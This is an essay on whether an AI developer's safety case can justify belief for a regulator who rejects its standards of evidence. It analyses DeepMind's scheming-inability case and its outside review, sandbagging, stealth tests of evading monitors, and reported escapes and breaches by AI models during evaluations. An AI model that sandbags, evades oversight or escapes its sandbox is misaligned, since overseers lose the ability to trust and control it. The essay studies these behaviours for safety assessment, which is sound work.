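# Whether a safety argument that satisfies a developer can justify belief for a regulator who rejects its standards

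## Safety arguments, justification and standards of evidence

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Firms in the nuclear, rail and aviation industries have written safety cases for decades, and some developers of advanced AI models have begun to write them too. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes the safety case, and somebody else, often a regulator, then decides whether to rely on it. The two may disagree about standards of evidence as well as facts. These standards are rules about what counts as evidence for a claim, how much it counts, and how much is enough. A regulator may reject the standards on which the developer's argument depends. Whether the argument can still give the regulator good reason to believe its conclusion is a problem for epistemology, the philosophical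 study of knowledge and reasonable belief, as much as for engineering.

### How a safety case works

Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with checklists. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries followed, often after serious accidents. Under the older approach, regulators set technical requirements and firms showed that they met them. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) argues that this worked badly because firms came to tick boxes without understanding their risks, and because the emphasis on compliance held back innovation. A safety case makes the firm responsible for explaining why its system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them,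 the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. The reader presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator uses it to decide whether the system may go ahead. Sometimes the regulator both reviews and decides. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, puts the operator first among the case's readers. Its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases* (June 2026), calls the operator the "owner and prime user" of the case and adds that the document should also allow for independent review, which may include the regulator's own. The guide replaces two earlier ones, and ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to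 remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presents the change as part of an effort to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical, operational documents. Feakins and colleagues quote a common definition on which a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Whether an argument is compelling, unlike whether it is valid, depends on the reader, so a document that serves its owner well can fail to convince the regulator.

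Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which regulates general-purpose AI models, has been able to request technical documents from providers, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code's safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories give the AI Office a detailed justification of why a model's risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to requiring a safety case.

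*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how developers might build a safety case for cyber risk. The case starts with a broad claim that nobody could test directly, e.g. that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The writer works down from this claim using two main kinds of argument. Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as the various ways an attacker might use the system, and is sound only if the parts cover the whole. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that is easier to test. For example, the writer infers that a model is poor at finding real vulnerabilities from its failure on practice tasks, which is justified only if the tasks represent real conditions. These conditions enter the case as side-claims and may need support of their own. The lowest-level claims are specific enough to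 be supported directly by evidence such as test results, expert opinion or development logs.

Feakins and colleagues fault the template at one point, where the claim that the system poses no risk from novel kinds of attack rests directly on evidence about monitoring and emergency plans, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. A reader with different standards of evidence is most likely to object to that kind of argument, so a document that leaves it out omits the reasoning the two sides would need to discuss.

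A good safety case also records its defeaters, which are considerations that would remove or weaken the support for its argument. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for making such cases more rigorous, distinguishes two types. An undercutting defeater attacks the link between evidence and claim, for example by showing that the engineers did too little testing or tested last year's version. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby count belief in a safety case as justified when the assessors have attended to every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Other doubts may remain if someone has examined them and made a conscious decision about them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to the cyber template, which claims that monitoring will detect all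 novel attacks within a day. If there is a defeater against the evidence for that claim, the developer must defeat it, mitigate it, or recast it as a residual risk that people have to accept if they deploy the system. This standard depends heavily on which doubts count as credible, and a regulator may press one that the developer dismisses.

### Three hundred failed trials

An invented case, modelled loosely on the template, brings the difficulty out. A developer wants to release a model and claims that it cannot carry out a certain harmful cyberattack unaided, i.e. with no person helping it along. Engineers built practice tasks that resemble the attack and ran 300 trials, and the model failed every one. The argument goes as follows:

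1. The model failed all 300 trials on the practice tasks.
2. So, at 95% confidence, its success rate per trial is below about 1%.
3. The tasks and the test conditions are close enough to the real attack that a model able to carry it out would have done better than this.
4. So the model cannot carry out the attack unaided.

In step 2, if the model succeeds in each trial with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A model with a success rate of 1% or more would therefore fail all 300 trials less than 5% of the time, which is why statisticians call 1% a 95% upper bound (the exact figure is 0.99%). Saying that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 1% is a different claim, and it requires a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence. The bound also depends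 heavily on independence. If the engineers made thirty attempts at each of ten tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, they have closer to ten independent trials than 300, and ten failures give an upper bound of about 26%.

The regulator, the official who has to decide, accepts all of this, including the independence. But she denies that behavioural tests alone, however many the developer runs, can support such a serious claim. She therefore objects to the kind of support the developer offers for moving from step 2 to step 4. She does not allege that the model is dangerous or that the engineers cheated.

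Some researchers share the regulator's doubts. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They argue that testing at the point of deployment, without attention to earlier decisions, would be insufficient in any other safety-critical industry. Goemans and colleagues themselves list ways in which a test can understate what a model can do. The evaluators may give it poor tools or instructions, or the model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Three hundred more failed attempts under the same conditions would not rule out either. A low success rate also does not show inability. If the true rate were 1%, an attacker who ran the model a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

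Still, her standard needs a defence just as the developer's does. Goemans and colleagues built their template on inability because they consider it the simplest and best understood argument that a system will not do something. If she can name no other evidence that a developer could realistically supply, her rule would exclude harmless models along with dangerous ones. Neither party can yet settle the matter by pointing to established practice. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable models.

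The example fits a model of modest ability, but a general claim of this type is no longer plausible for the strongest models. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026 and breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, after a misconfiguration left them with internet access.

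### What "justified" can mean

Whether the regulator would be justified in believing the developer's claim may depend on what "justified" means, because the word covers several conditions that are usually met together but may not be in this case.

One condition is that the evidence supports the claim. The 300 failures may make it reasonable to conclude that the model cannot carry out the attack, and if they do, they would do so even if nobody had read the results. (Philosophers dispute whether this sort of support exists independently of anybody's standards.) Whether a given person has the evidence is a separate question. The engineers have had it since the day of the test, and the regulator has had it since she received the file, provided she can understand it. Someone who has good evidence for a claim has what philosophers call propositional justification, which means she has good reason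 to believe the claim, whether or not she does believe it.

Doxastic justification, from the Greek word for belief, requires more than having good evidence for a claim. The person must also believe the claim because of that evidence. An executive might read the test report but believe that the model is harmless because the launch date depends on it. His evidence may be excellent, but his belief does not rest on it; he would have believed the same if the model had succeeded in forty trials. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can affect the quality of the argument when developers write their own safety cases. The same pressures can also lead developers to believe the conclusion of a sound argument for reasons unrelated to the argument.

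Lastly, a person may be able to show a challenger that the evidence supports the claim. Whether this succeeds depends partly on the challenger and which premises she will grant. An experienced technician can be right to trust a test rig without being able to explain why, and a skilled advocate can persuade a challenger with a bad argument. A licensing regime has good reason to require developers to show that the evidence supports their claims before they get a licence. But a developer who cannot do so may still have a justified belief, and the regulator may still have good reason to believe what she has declined to grant. A belief is justified if a person holds it on grounds good enough to make holding it reasonable, whether or not it is true. This requires that the evidence supports the belief, that the person has that evidence, and that she bases her belief on it, but not that she can persuade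 a challenger.

Philosophers also disagree about what a person's justification can depend on. Internalists hold that it depends only on what she can become aware of by reflection, such as her experiences, her reasons and how these seem to her to bear on the claim. Externalists let it depend on facts that may be hidden from her, above all on whether the process that produced her belief tends to produce true ones. Kaas and Habli apply an externalist theory, reliabilism, to safety cases. On this theory, the belief that a system is acceptably safe is justified if the process behind it, such as reading and understanding the test results, reliably leads to true beliefs. Bloomfield and Rushby's criterion leans towards internalism, since it depends largely on which doubts the assessors have identified and consciously dealt with. If tests like the developer's do separate dangerous models from harmless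 ones, an externalist can hold that a belief the regulator formed by reading the results would be justified even though she denies that the method works, unless her own doubts defeat it. An internalist would find much less to justify the belief, because the tests do not seem reliable to her.

### Believing a claim and accepting it

A regulator can license a model without believing that it is safe. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance, which ordinary talk often treats as the same. By his definition, which Alston quotes in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, to believe something is to be normally disposed to feel it true when one considers the matter. To accept something is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when settling a particular question, "whether or not one feels it to be true". Belief is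 involuntary and comes in degrees, while acceptance is voluntary and, for Cohen, all or nothing. Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members believe or what they accept, and one can ask the same of a regulator's licence.

Alston illustrates acceptance with an example from American football. The captain of the defence thinks the other side will most likely run the ball through the middle. He is far from sure, but he has to place his players somewhere, so he takes the run as a premise and lines them up accordingly. Alston distinguishes acceptance from a working assumption, which involves a less positive attitude to the claim. A regulator who permits a small supervised trial of a model is arguably making a working assumption that the model cannot carry out the attack, whereas one who grants a full licence on that ground has accepted the claim.

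A regulator can accept that a model is safe enough without believing it, and the reverse is also possible. If the law entitles any developer that passes certain tests to a licence, she may treat the claim as settled for that decision and keep her doubts. Or she may read the file, become convinced, and refuse the licence because the developer has left out a required document. Alston counts the tendency to reason from a claim as part of believing it, so on his view the convinced regulator has that tendency but holds it in check. Cohen assigns reasoning from premises to acceptance alone. On either account, her decision about the licence is poor evidence of what she believes, and even poorer evidence of what she would be justified in believing. The reasons for accepting a claim can also differ from the reasons for believing it. A long delay to a useful product may be a reason to accept that the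 model is safe enough, but it is much less clear that it could be a reason to believe it.

### The question in two parts

A regulator may have the whole file, understand every step of the argument, and still reject the developer's standard, under which 300 failed trials would be enough evidence. Either standard may be mistaken.

The first part of the question is whether the regulator would be justified in believing, on the strength of the developer's argument, that the model cannot carry out the attack, while she still rejects the developer's standard. Whether she will be persuaded and whether she ought to issue a licence are separate questions. Other grounds for the same conclusion, such as her own inspection, would not settle this, because the question is what justification the developer's argument can give her.

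The second part of the question is what would make a justification common to both. Two people can each be justified in believing a claim without sharing a justification for it. The developer might rely on the 300 trials, and the regulator on a study of how the engineers trained the model and what its training data contained. Both could have good grounds for the belief while regarding the other's as worthless. If the regulator's study then turned out to contain an error, she would have no other grounds she accepted. On the plainest reading of "common", each party has the justification and can believe on the basis of it, so a common justification would also settle the first part in the developer's favour. The converse does not hold, because the developer's argument might justify the regulator's belief, as some externalists would allow, even if she denied that it was a justification at all.

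## How a developer's and a regulator's standards can differ

A regulator who says that 300 failed trials are not enough may want more trials, trials of something else, or evidence that does not come from trials. She may think the developer has to dispel a doubt, while the developer thinks the regulator has to substantiate it. She might conceivably distrust any inference from what a system has done to what it will do. A developer who misreads the objection can spend months gathering evidence that does not answer it.

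### Five kinds of difference

The simplest disagreement is about how much confidence to require. A regulator who wants the developer's 1% bound at 99% confidence instead of 95% needs 459 failed attempts in a row, and one who wants a bound of 0.1% at 95% confidence needs about 3,000. More evidence can settle this disagreement if the required number of trials is feasible. For systems that could cause severe harm, however, safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A bound that low would take about three billion consecutive failed attempts. If each trial lasted a minute and a thousand ran at once, the testing would take nearly six years, so in practice a regulator who wants that much confidence needs evidence other than tests.

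Established industries often set the required level of safety in advance. Feakins and colleagues describe one such scheme, safety integrity levels, in which a risk assessment sets a target level that determines how far engineers must reduce the risk. Industry standards usually underpin the scheme. AI developers have similar thresholds but choose their own, and Google acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The right level depends partly on how serious an error would be.

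The two parties may also differ over which failures the argument has to rule out. The developer claims that the model cannot carry out the attack unaided. The regulator may be more worried about a criminal who uses the model for the hardest step and does the rest himself, or about a version with better tools and memory that lasts between sessions. She would learn very little about either from another thousand trials of the bare model. The developer needs a wider analysis, starting from the ways harm could occur and working back to what the tests must cover, or else it has to limit its claim.

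A wider analysis will not help if the developer and the regulator disagree about what counts as harm. Feakins and colleagues point out that some work on AI safety cases considers only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model with a badly specified goal is a hazard only when it could do damage on that scale, and who decides. A rule has to settle who decides, because analyzing the model will not.

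The regulator objects to the kind of evidence the 300 trials provide, so 3,000 trials would not satisfy her either. She might accept records of what the training data contained, an examination of the model's internal workings, or an account of how the engineers controlled changes to it. But the developer may not be able to supply anything good enough. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, to be difficult to apply to large neural networks. If no developer can supply the evidence she requires, her rule amounts to a ban, and she should be prepared to defend it as one.

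Sometimes both sides have the same evidence and agree about its strength, but disagree about which side should prevail if it is inconclusive. Suppose the developer has found no sign that the model was sandbagging, and the regulator replies that nobody has shown it was not. Both statements are true, so the two sides need a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Google has such a rule for its own models in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). If staff "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a critical capability level (a threshold at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm), they label it accordingly and add protections.

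Nobody can rule out every conceivable doubt, so it seems fair to ask the regulator for some reason to take a doubt seriously before the developer has to answer it. She has such a reason in the case of sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during testing. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Google's Gemini models sometimes correctly recognised a simulated scenario as a test, and that they typically behaved more safely when they did. Recognising a test is one condition for sandbagging, though this finding does not show that the models hid any abilities.

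Finally, the developer and the regulator might trust different basic principles of reasoning. Anyone who learns from tests assumes that observed cases are some guide to unobserved ones. A regulator could refuse to assume this about AI models and hold that no amount or kind of past behaviour supports any conclusion about what a model will do next. Neither better tests nor years of trouble-free use would persuade her. Perhaps nothing could resolve this disagreement, and philosophers dispute whether either side would then be right. It is easily confused with a disagreement about kinds of evidence. One way to tell them apart is to ask the regulator what evidence she would accept. If she can name some, even if it would be very expensive to produce, the disagreement is about kinds of evidence, and the two sides still share enough to argue about it.

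### DeepMind's argument about scheming

A safety case from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and an outside review of it make it possible to see which of these differences arise in practice. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues published the case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro has no such aims would be hard, so they argue that it could not do severe harm even if it had them. The setting is "internal deployment", meaning use within the company. The argument goes roughly as follows:

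1. To cause severe harm in this setting, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Stealth here means the ability to evade oversight, and situational awareness means the ability to work out relevant details of one's own deployment and use them. The harms are sabotage of the company's code, research and decisions. The case argues by analogy with employees that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause them. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. The case cites expert consensus for its claim about situational awareness.

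The evidence for step 2 comes from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test that Google describes, the model works as a customer support agent and can resolve tickets faster by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the model must work out how the checks operate to get a high score. In one of the awareness tests, the model's settings severely limit how much it can write at a time, and it can finish the task only by noticing the limit and changing the settings.

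Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, with some redundancy, because lacking either ability would be enough to establish it. But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that the claims about both abilities rest on the same method of testing. A model that deliberately did badly on tests could therefore undermine both claims.

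### The external review

Six people carried out the review and published it in April 2026. Each worked on it for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London, and some had not worked on safety cases before. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers had to rely on published material. They contrast this limited contact with the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

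Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires side-claims to justify every step of a safety case, so that the top claim follows deductively if everything below it is true. Writers cannot attach a test result directly to a claim, but must first argue that the result supports the claim. They can also include methods common to many cases as "theories", which state the conditions under which those methods apply.

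Assessors then examine the case from what Barrett and colleagues call the positive, negative and residual-doubt views. In the positive view, they check whether the reasoning is valid and whether each step is well enough justified to accept as true. In the negative view, they look for defeaters and may develop a counter-case, an organised argument that the original has not justified its conclusion. In the residual-doubt view, they check whether somebody has assessed the remaining risks and knowingly accepted them.

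The reviewers first read DeepMind's case separately, to avoid groupthink, and then divided up the work. The published case contained no model of the system it covered, so they made one with eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve results, the language model's memory, its access to tools, and its monitors. DeepMind had tested only one of these components, the language model itself. The reviewers also worked out for themselves how the system could cause harm. They concluded that the case supported a highly critical decision, given how severe the harm could be, how many systems the model might touch and how uncertain it was that anyone could stop it. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter its makers' confirmation bias.

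### What the reviewers found

DeepMind's results supported narrow claims better than broad ones. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if it was true than if it was false, and graded the answer on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They found the same pattern for situational awareness. The reviewers gave no figures because they thought the necessary probabilities were too subjective.

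Much of this weakness arises because few of the tests were informative. Only two of the stealth tests provided much evidence. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other, it had to evade a monitor for prohibited content. Failure on the customer support task might reflect poor planning as much as poor stealth, and the reviewers counted the remaining two stealth tests as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on the same ability, noticing that a task is impossible without changing a configuration file, so there were effectively about three distinct awareness tests.

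The reviewers also challenged step 1 by looking for severe harm that had occurred under ordinary oversight without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the harm required only that a change reach a privileged system and that ordinary controls fail to stop it.

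These examples weaken DeepMind's premise, though less than the reviewers suggest. They had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident, and Knight Capital lost less than half that sum. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument is about how oversight affects someone who means harm. A saboteur could still submit one bad change that looked like a mistake, which would require the right access more than exceptional skill. The reviewers briefly mention a closer parallel, the French bank Société Générale, which lost billions of euros in 2008 after a trader concealed unauthorised bets.

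Some of the routes to harm that the reviewers themselves describe require neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, a researcher tests a model in a sandbox that is meant to be isolated but is badly configured, with powerful credentials and unrestricted internet access. This kind of misconfiguration led to the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July. Those breaches were not severe harm by the reviewers' definition, but they show that the route was realistic.

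The reviewers then developed three counter-cases to show that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion in the strong form it stated, not that severe harm would happen. One counter-case concerns DeepMind's reliance on tests. DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging, and a behavioural test cannot distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it and does not act on it. DeepMind's safety case also contains no argument that behavioural tests are a sufficient method for supporting a claim this serious, and the reviewers think they are not, at least when the system is a black box and the decision is highly critical.

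Another counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind never specified who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or how they would shut the model down. The analogy between AI systems and employees is also weak, since AI systems work faster and produce more than people can check, and many copies of one model can fail in the same way at once. Human reviewers get tired and come to trust the machine. DeepMind's own tests found that models could sway people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time.

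The remaining objection is that evidence about a product cannot justify deploying it without evidence about the organisation behind it. Test results for one version may not hold for the next unless the developer controls changes carefully. Someone also has to verify the test software, which an internally deployed model might be able to tamper with. Commercial pressure may also override safety judgements unless people in the organisation have the authority to stop a release.

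### Which objections the developer should accept

The table sorts the main objections by the kind of difference they involve. It also shows whether the problem each one raises would be a fault by the developer's own standards, which include the limitations DeepMind acknowledged, Google's published rules, and the ordinary requirement that a conclusion follow from its premises.

| Objection | Kind of difference | By the developer's own standards |
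|---|---|---|
| The awareness tests amount to about three, and the human scores used to judge stealth are few and noisy | Confidence required | A fault: DeepMind had noted that the tests might be too specific and the human scores unreliable |
| Testing alone cannot show a failure rate near one in a billion | Confidence required | Not a fault: DeepMind set no numerical target |
| The top claim covers all misaligned behaviour, but the argument covers only scheming | Failures to rule out | A fault: the conclusion goes further than the premises |
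| Ordinary changes have caused severe harm under normal oversight | Failures to rule out | A fault if "severe" has the reviewers' meaning |
| The tests left out most of the deployed system | Failures to rule out | Partly a fault: Google now says it seeks to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model |
| The premise about oversight rests on an analogy | Evidence admitted | A fault: the case cites "threat modelling and examples" but supplies neither |
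| Behavioural tests alone cannot support so serious a claim | Evidence admitted | Not a fault |
| There is no evidence about the developer's processes and organisation | Evidence admitted | Not a fault |
| Nobody has ruled out sandbagging | Burden of proof | A fault: DeepMind listed this doubt, and Google's "cannot rule out" rule counts against the model |
| DeepMind left acknowledged doubts standing without assessing the risk | Burden of proof | Unclear: Google had set no criteria for accepting this kind of risk |
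| The case attaches evidence to claims without arguing for the link | Burden of proof | Not a fault: this is a rule of the reviewers' notation |

None of these objections disputes basic principles of reasoning. The closest is the complaint that tests show only behaviour, while the claim is about a hidden ability. But the reviewers say it would help to use methods that probe a model's internal states and techniques designed to draw out hidden abilities, so they are objecting to the kind of evidence. Both sides generalise from samples and treat a counter-example as a problem for a general claim. They also have fairly similar technical backgrounds, so their dispute is weak evidence about disputes between a developer and a regulator with less in common.

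The two sides also agreed on much of what might be wrong with the argument. When the reviewers checked its logic, they listed twenty defeaters and said DeepMind had already noted ten of them. The two sides disagreed about how much an acknowledged doubt should count. DeepMind called its doubts important but expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had neither quantified the risks nor explained why they were acceptable, and that nobody could accept them on that basis.

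A regulator who raised the objections about sandbagging or oversight would not be imposing an outside standard, so the developer could not dismiss them on that ground. But she would first have to defend her own standard if she wanted to reject behavioural tests as insufficient in principle or demand a failure rate of one in a billion.

### How fair the review was

The reviewers held the case to the standard they thought appropriate for a deployment decision, but it may have been a research exercise. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and sets no explicit risk acceptance criteria for them. If the case was meant as a first attempt at a new kind of argument, complaints that it lacks a hazard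 log or a numerical risk target are less relevant.

However, Google later used the argument to discount a worrying finding about a model it was releasing. In November 2025 it reported that outside testers had found Gemini 3 Pro to have a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. It concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model, which had solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges, was "insufficiently capable of stealth and situational awareness". Google called the approach exploratory in the same report, but when a company relies on an argument in this way, outsiders can reasonably judge it as part of the case for release. Under Google's April 2026 framework, a model that reaches a set level of stealth and situational awareness must undergo periodic risk assessments, although Google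 requires a full safety case only at its higher, critical levels.

The definition of severe harm is a more serious limitation. DeepMind researchers had written elsewhere that severe harms are those "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and that society should decide where the threshold lies. The reviewers could not assess the claim without a threshold, so they based one on a New York law and a British government scale. Their threshold is probably much lower than the one DeepMind had in mind. A software outage that costs $2 billion is severe by the reviewers' definition but might well not be by DeepMind's, in which case the CrowdStrike example would not contradict the premise. Some of the dispute may therefore be about what "severe" means. DeepMind is still at fault for leaving the term undefined, because people need to know what counts as severe harm to check a claim that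 a model could not cause it.

The reviewers' standards deserve scrutiny too. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, and DeepMind had not presented its case in that form. The reviewers acknowledge that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind. If no developer can yet meet their standard, it would ban every model capable of severe harm, and they too would have to defend that ban. But their main findings do not seem to depend on the method, because they report that many of their concerns were evident when they first read the case, before the structured analysis began.

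In August 2026 Barrett and Bloomfield, with a partly different team, tested whether anyone outside Google could rely on the argument. They imagined a robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 and reuse DeepMind's safety case. They found that the case would not work for the company, which wanted to keep losses below $10 million, far below any plausible threshold for severe harm. The case also still had unresolved defeaters, and it assumed DeepMind's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. They therefore argue that DeepMind's case appeared to be about inability but was really about control.

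The team made progress by adding controls around the agent and considering a less critical decision than whether to deploy it, namely whether to invest in developing those controls and gathering evidence about them. A developer and a regulator could similarly agree, for example, on a limited trial when the evidence cannot support a full licence. Barrett and colleagues also concluded, given the Hugging Face breach, that developers will probably no longer be able to use the original strategy, an inability argument, for the most capable models.

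## What rejecting a standard does to the regulator's own justification

A regulator who rejects the developer's standard of evidence may be wrong to do so. Suppose the argument from 300 failed trials is good because the practice tasks resemble the real attack, the model was not hiding anything, and a model able to carry out the attack would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. The regulator still thinks trials like these cannot support the conclusion. Whether she would be justified in believing the conclusion based on the argument depends on why she thinks so and on which theory of justification is right.

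### Two ways to be wrong about a good test

In the first of two invented cases, a respected laboratory has checked the developer's tests against twenty older models that have since carried out the attack, and reports that the tests passed nine of them as harmless. The regulator sensibly concludes that the tests are unreliable. But a clerk had mixed up two columns, and the tests had caught all twenty. The regulator could not have known this, so her rejection is well founded even though the standard is sound.

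In the second case, the laboratory's report is accurate, and she knows that the tests caught all twenty models. She could fairly complain that twenty is a small number, but she has a different objection. She holds as a rule that no record of what a system has failed to do can support a claim about what it is unable to do, because failure is not the same as inability. That is true, but it shows only that the trials do not prove the claim, and evidence can support a claim without proving it. Her rule is therefore a mistake. (A relativist would deny that there is any fact about whose rule is mistaken. Both cases assume that there is.)

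### Basing a belief on evidence one distrusts

Evidentialists hold that what a person is justified in believing depends on what her evidence supports. On this view, the regulator's low opinion of the trials does not weaken the support they provide. In the first case, however, her evidence also includes the misleading report, which is an undercutting defeater, so her total evidence supports the conclusion much less than the trials alone would. In the second case she has no such report. Her rule is an opinion about evidence and adds nothing to that evidence, so she has as much propositional justification as the developer.

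To have a justified belief, she must also base it on that evidence, and she may be unable to base a belief on trials she considers worthless. On causal accounts of basing, a belief is based on whatever produces or sustains it in the right way, regardless of what the believer thinks of it. A man who insists that his old smoke alarm is useless may still come to believe that something is burning when it goes off. The regulator might similarly find that the 300 failures have convinced her despite her principles. Other accounts require the believer to regard the evidence as a reason for her belief, so on those accounts the regulator cannot base a belief on the trials until she gives up her rule.

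Even if she can base the belief on the trials, she might not do so in a way that makes it justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* discusses a pilot, Aisha, who correctly works out from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is at an altitude where lack of oxygen can impair pilots' reasoning without their feeling it, and where they get such calculations right only half the time, though her gauges are as accurate as before. Paul Silva argues that Aisha has propositional justification for believing that she has enough fuel but cannot hold the belief justifiably. He points out that acting on it would seem irrational.

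Aisha has evidence that her reasoning may be faulty, while the mistaken regulator has only a bad rule. But a similar worry applies to the regulator. If she believes the conclusion despite judging the trials worthless, her judgment doesn't affect what she believes, and she might have believed the conclusion just as readily if the trials really had been worthless.

Barker (2023), in *Deep Disagreement, Epistemic Norms, and Epistemic Self-trust*, argues that a person cannot rationally reject a norm of reasoning and keep the beliefs she formed by following it, unless another, uncontested norm supports them. This is because someone who ought to reject the norm loses any reasons it gave her. His argument applies to the regulator with the misleading report, who ought to distrust the tests given what she has read, but not clearly to the regulator with the mistaken rule, who ought not to have rejected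 the standard. It would cover her only if rejecting a standard removes the reasons it provides even when the rejection is a mistake.

### Foley and the regulator's deepest standards

Richard Foley would assess the regulator by her own deepest standards, which may not be the ones she announces. In *The Theory of Epistemic Rationality* (1987) and later books, he argues roughly that a belief is rational for a person if, after thinking about it as deeply as she could, she would regard holding it as a good way to reach the truth and avoid error.

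The case of the mistaken rule then depends on whether the rule is one of the regulator's deepest standards. She probably trusts a lock because skilled locksmiths have failed to pick it. If she would see on reflection that her rule forbids this too, and would give up the rule, then it is not one of her deepest standards. Believing the developer's conclusion could then be rational for her, and refusing to believe it would be a failure by her own deeper standards. If the rule would survive any amount of reflection, believing the conclusion would be irrational for her. In the case of the misleading report, reflection would not help, because she would still have good reason to trust the laboratory.

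Foley accepts the objection that, on his account, someone with absurd but stable standards would count as rational. He does not think that rationality guarantees truth or even reliability, and others can still criticise such a person as ignorant or badly mistaken. But rationality in his sense is therefore weaker than justified belief, which requires good enough grounds. A person's deepest standards may be too poor for her to judge whether her grounds meet that requirement.

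### Reliable methods and Norman the clairvoyant

On the simplest reliabilist view, the regulator's opinion of the trials does not matter, and her belief is justified in both cases as long as reading such results is a reliable method.

The standard objection comes from Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 described Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power or his having it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, though he has no other evidence of where the President is. BonJour argues that the belief is not justified, because from Norman's own point of view it is true by accident. Zalabardo replies in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that BonJour's arguments against externalism rely on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility.

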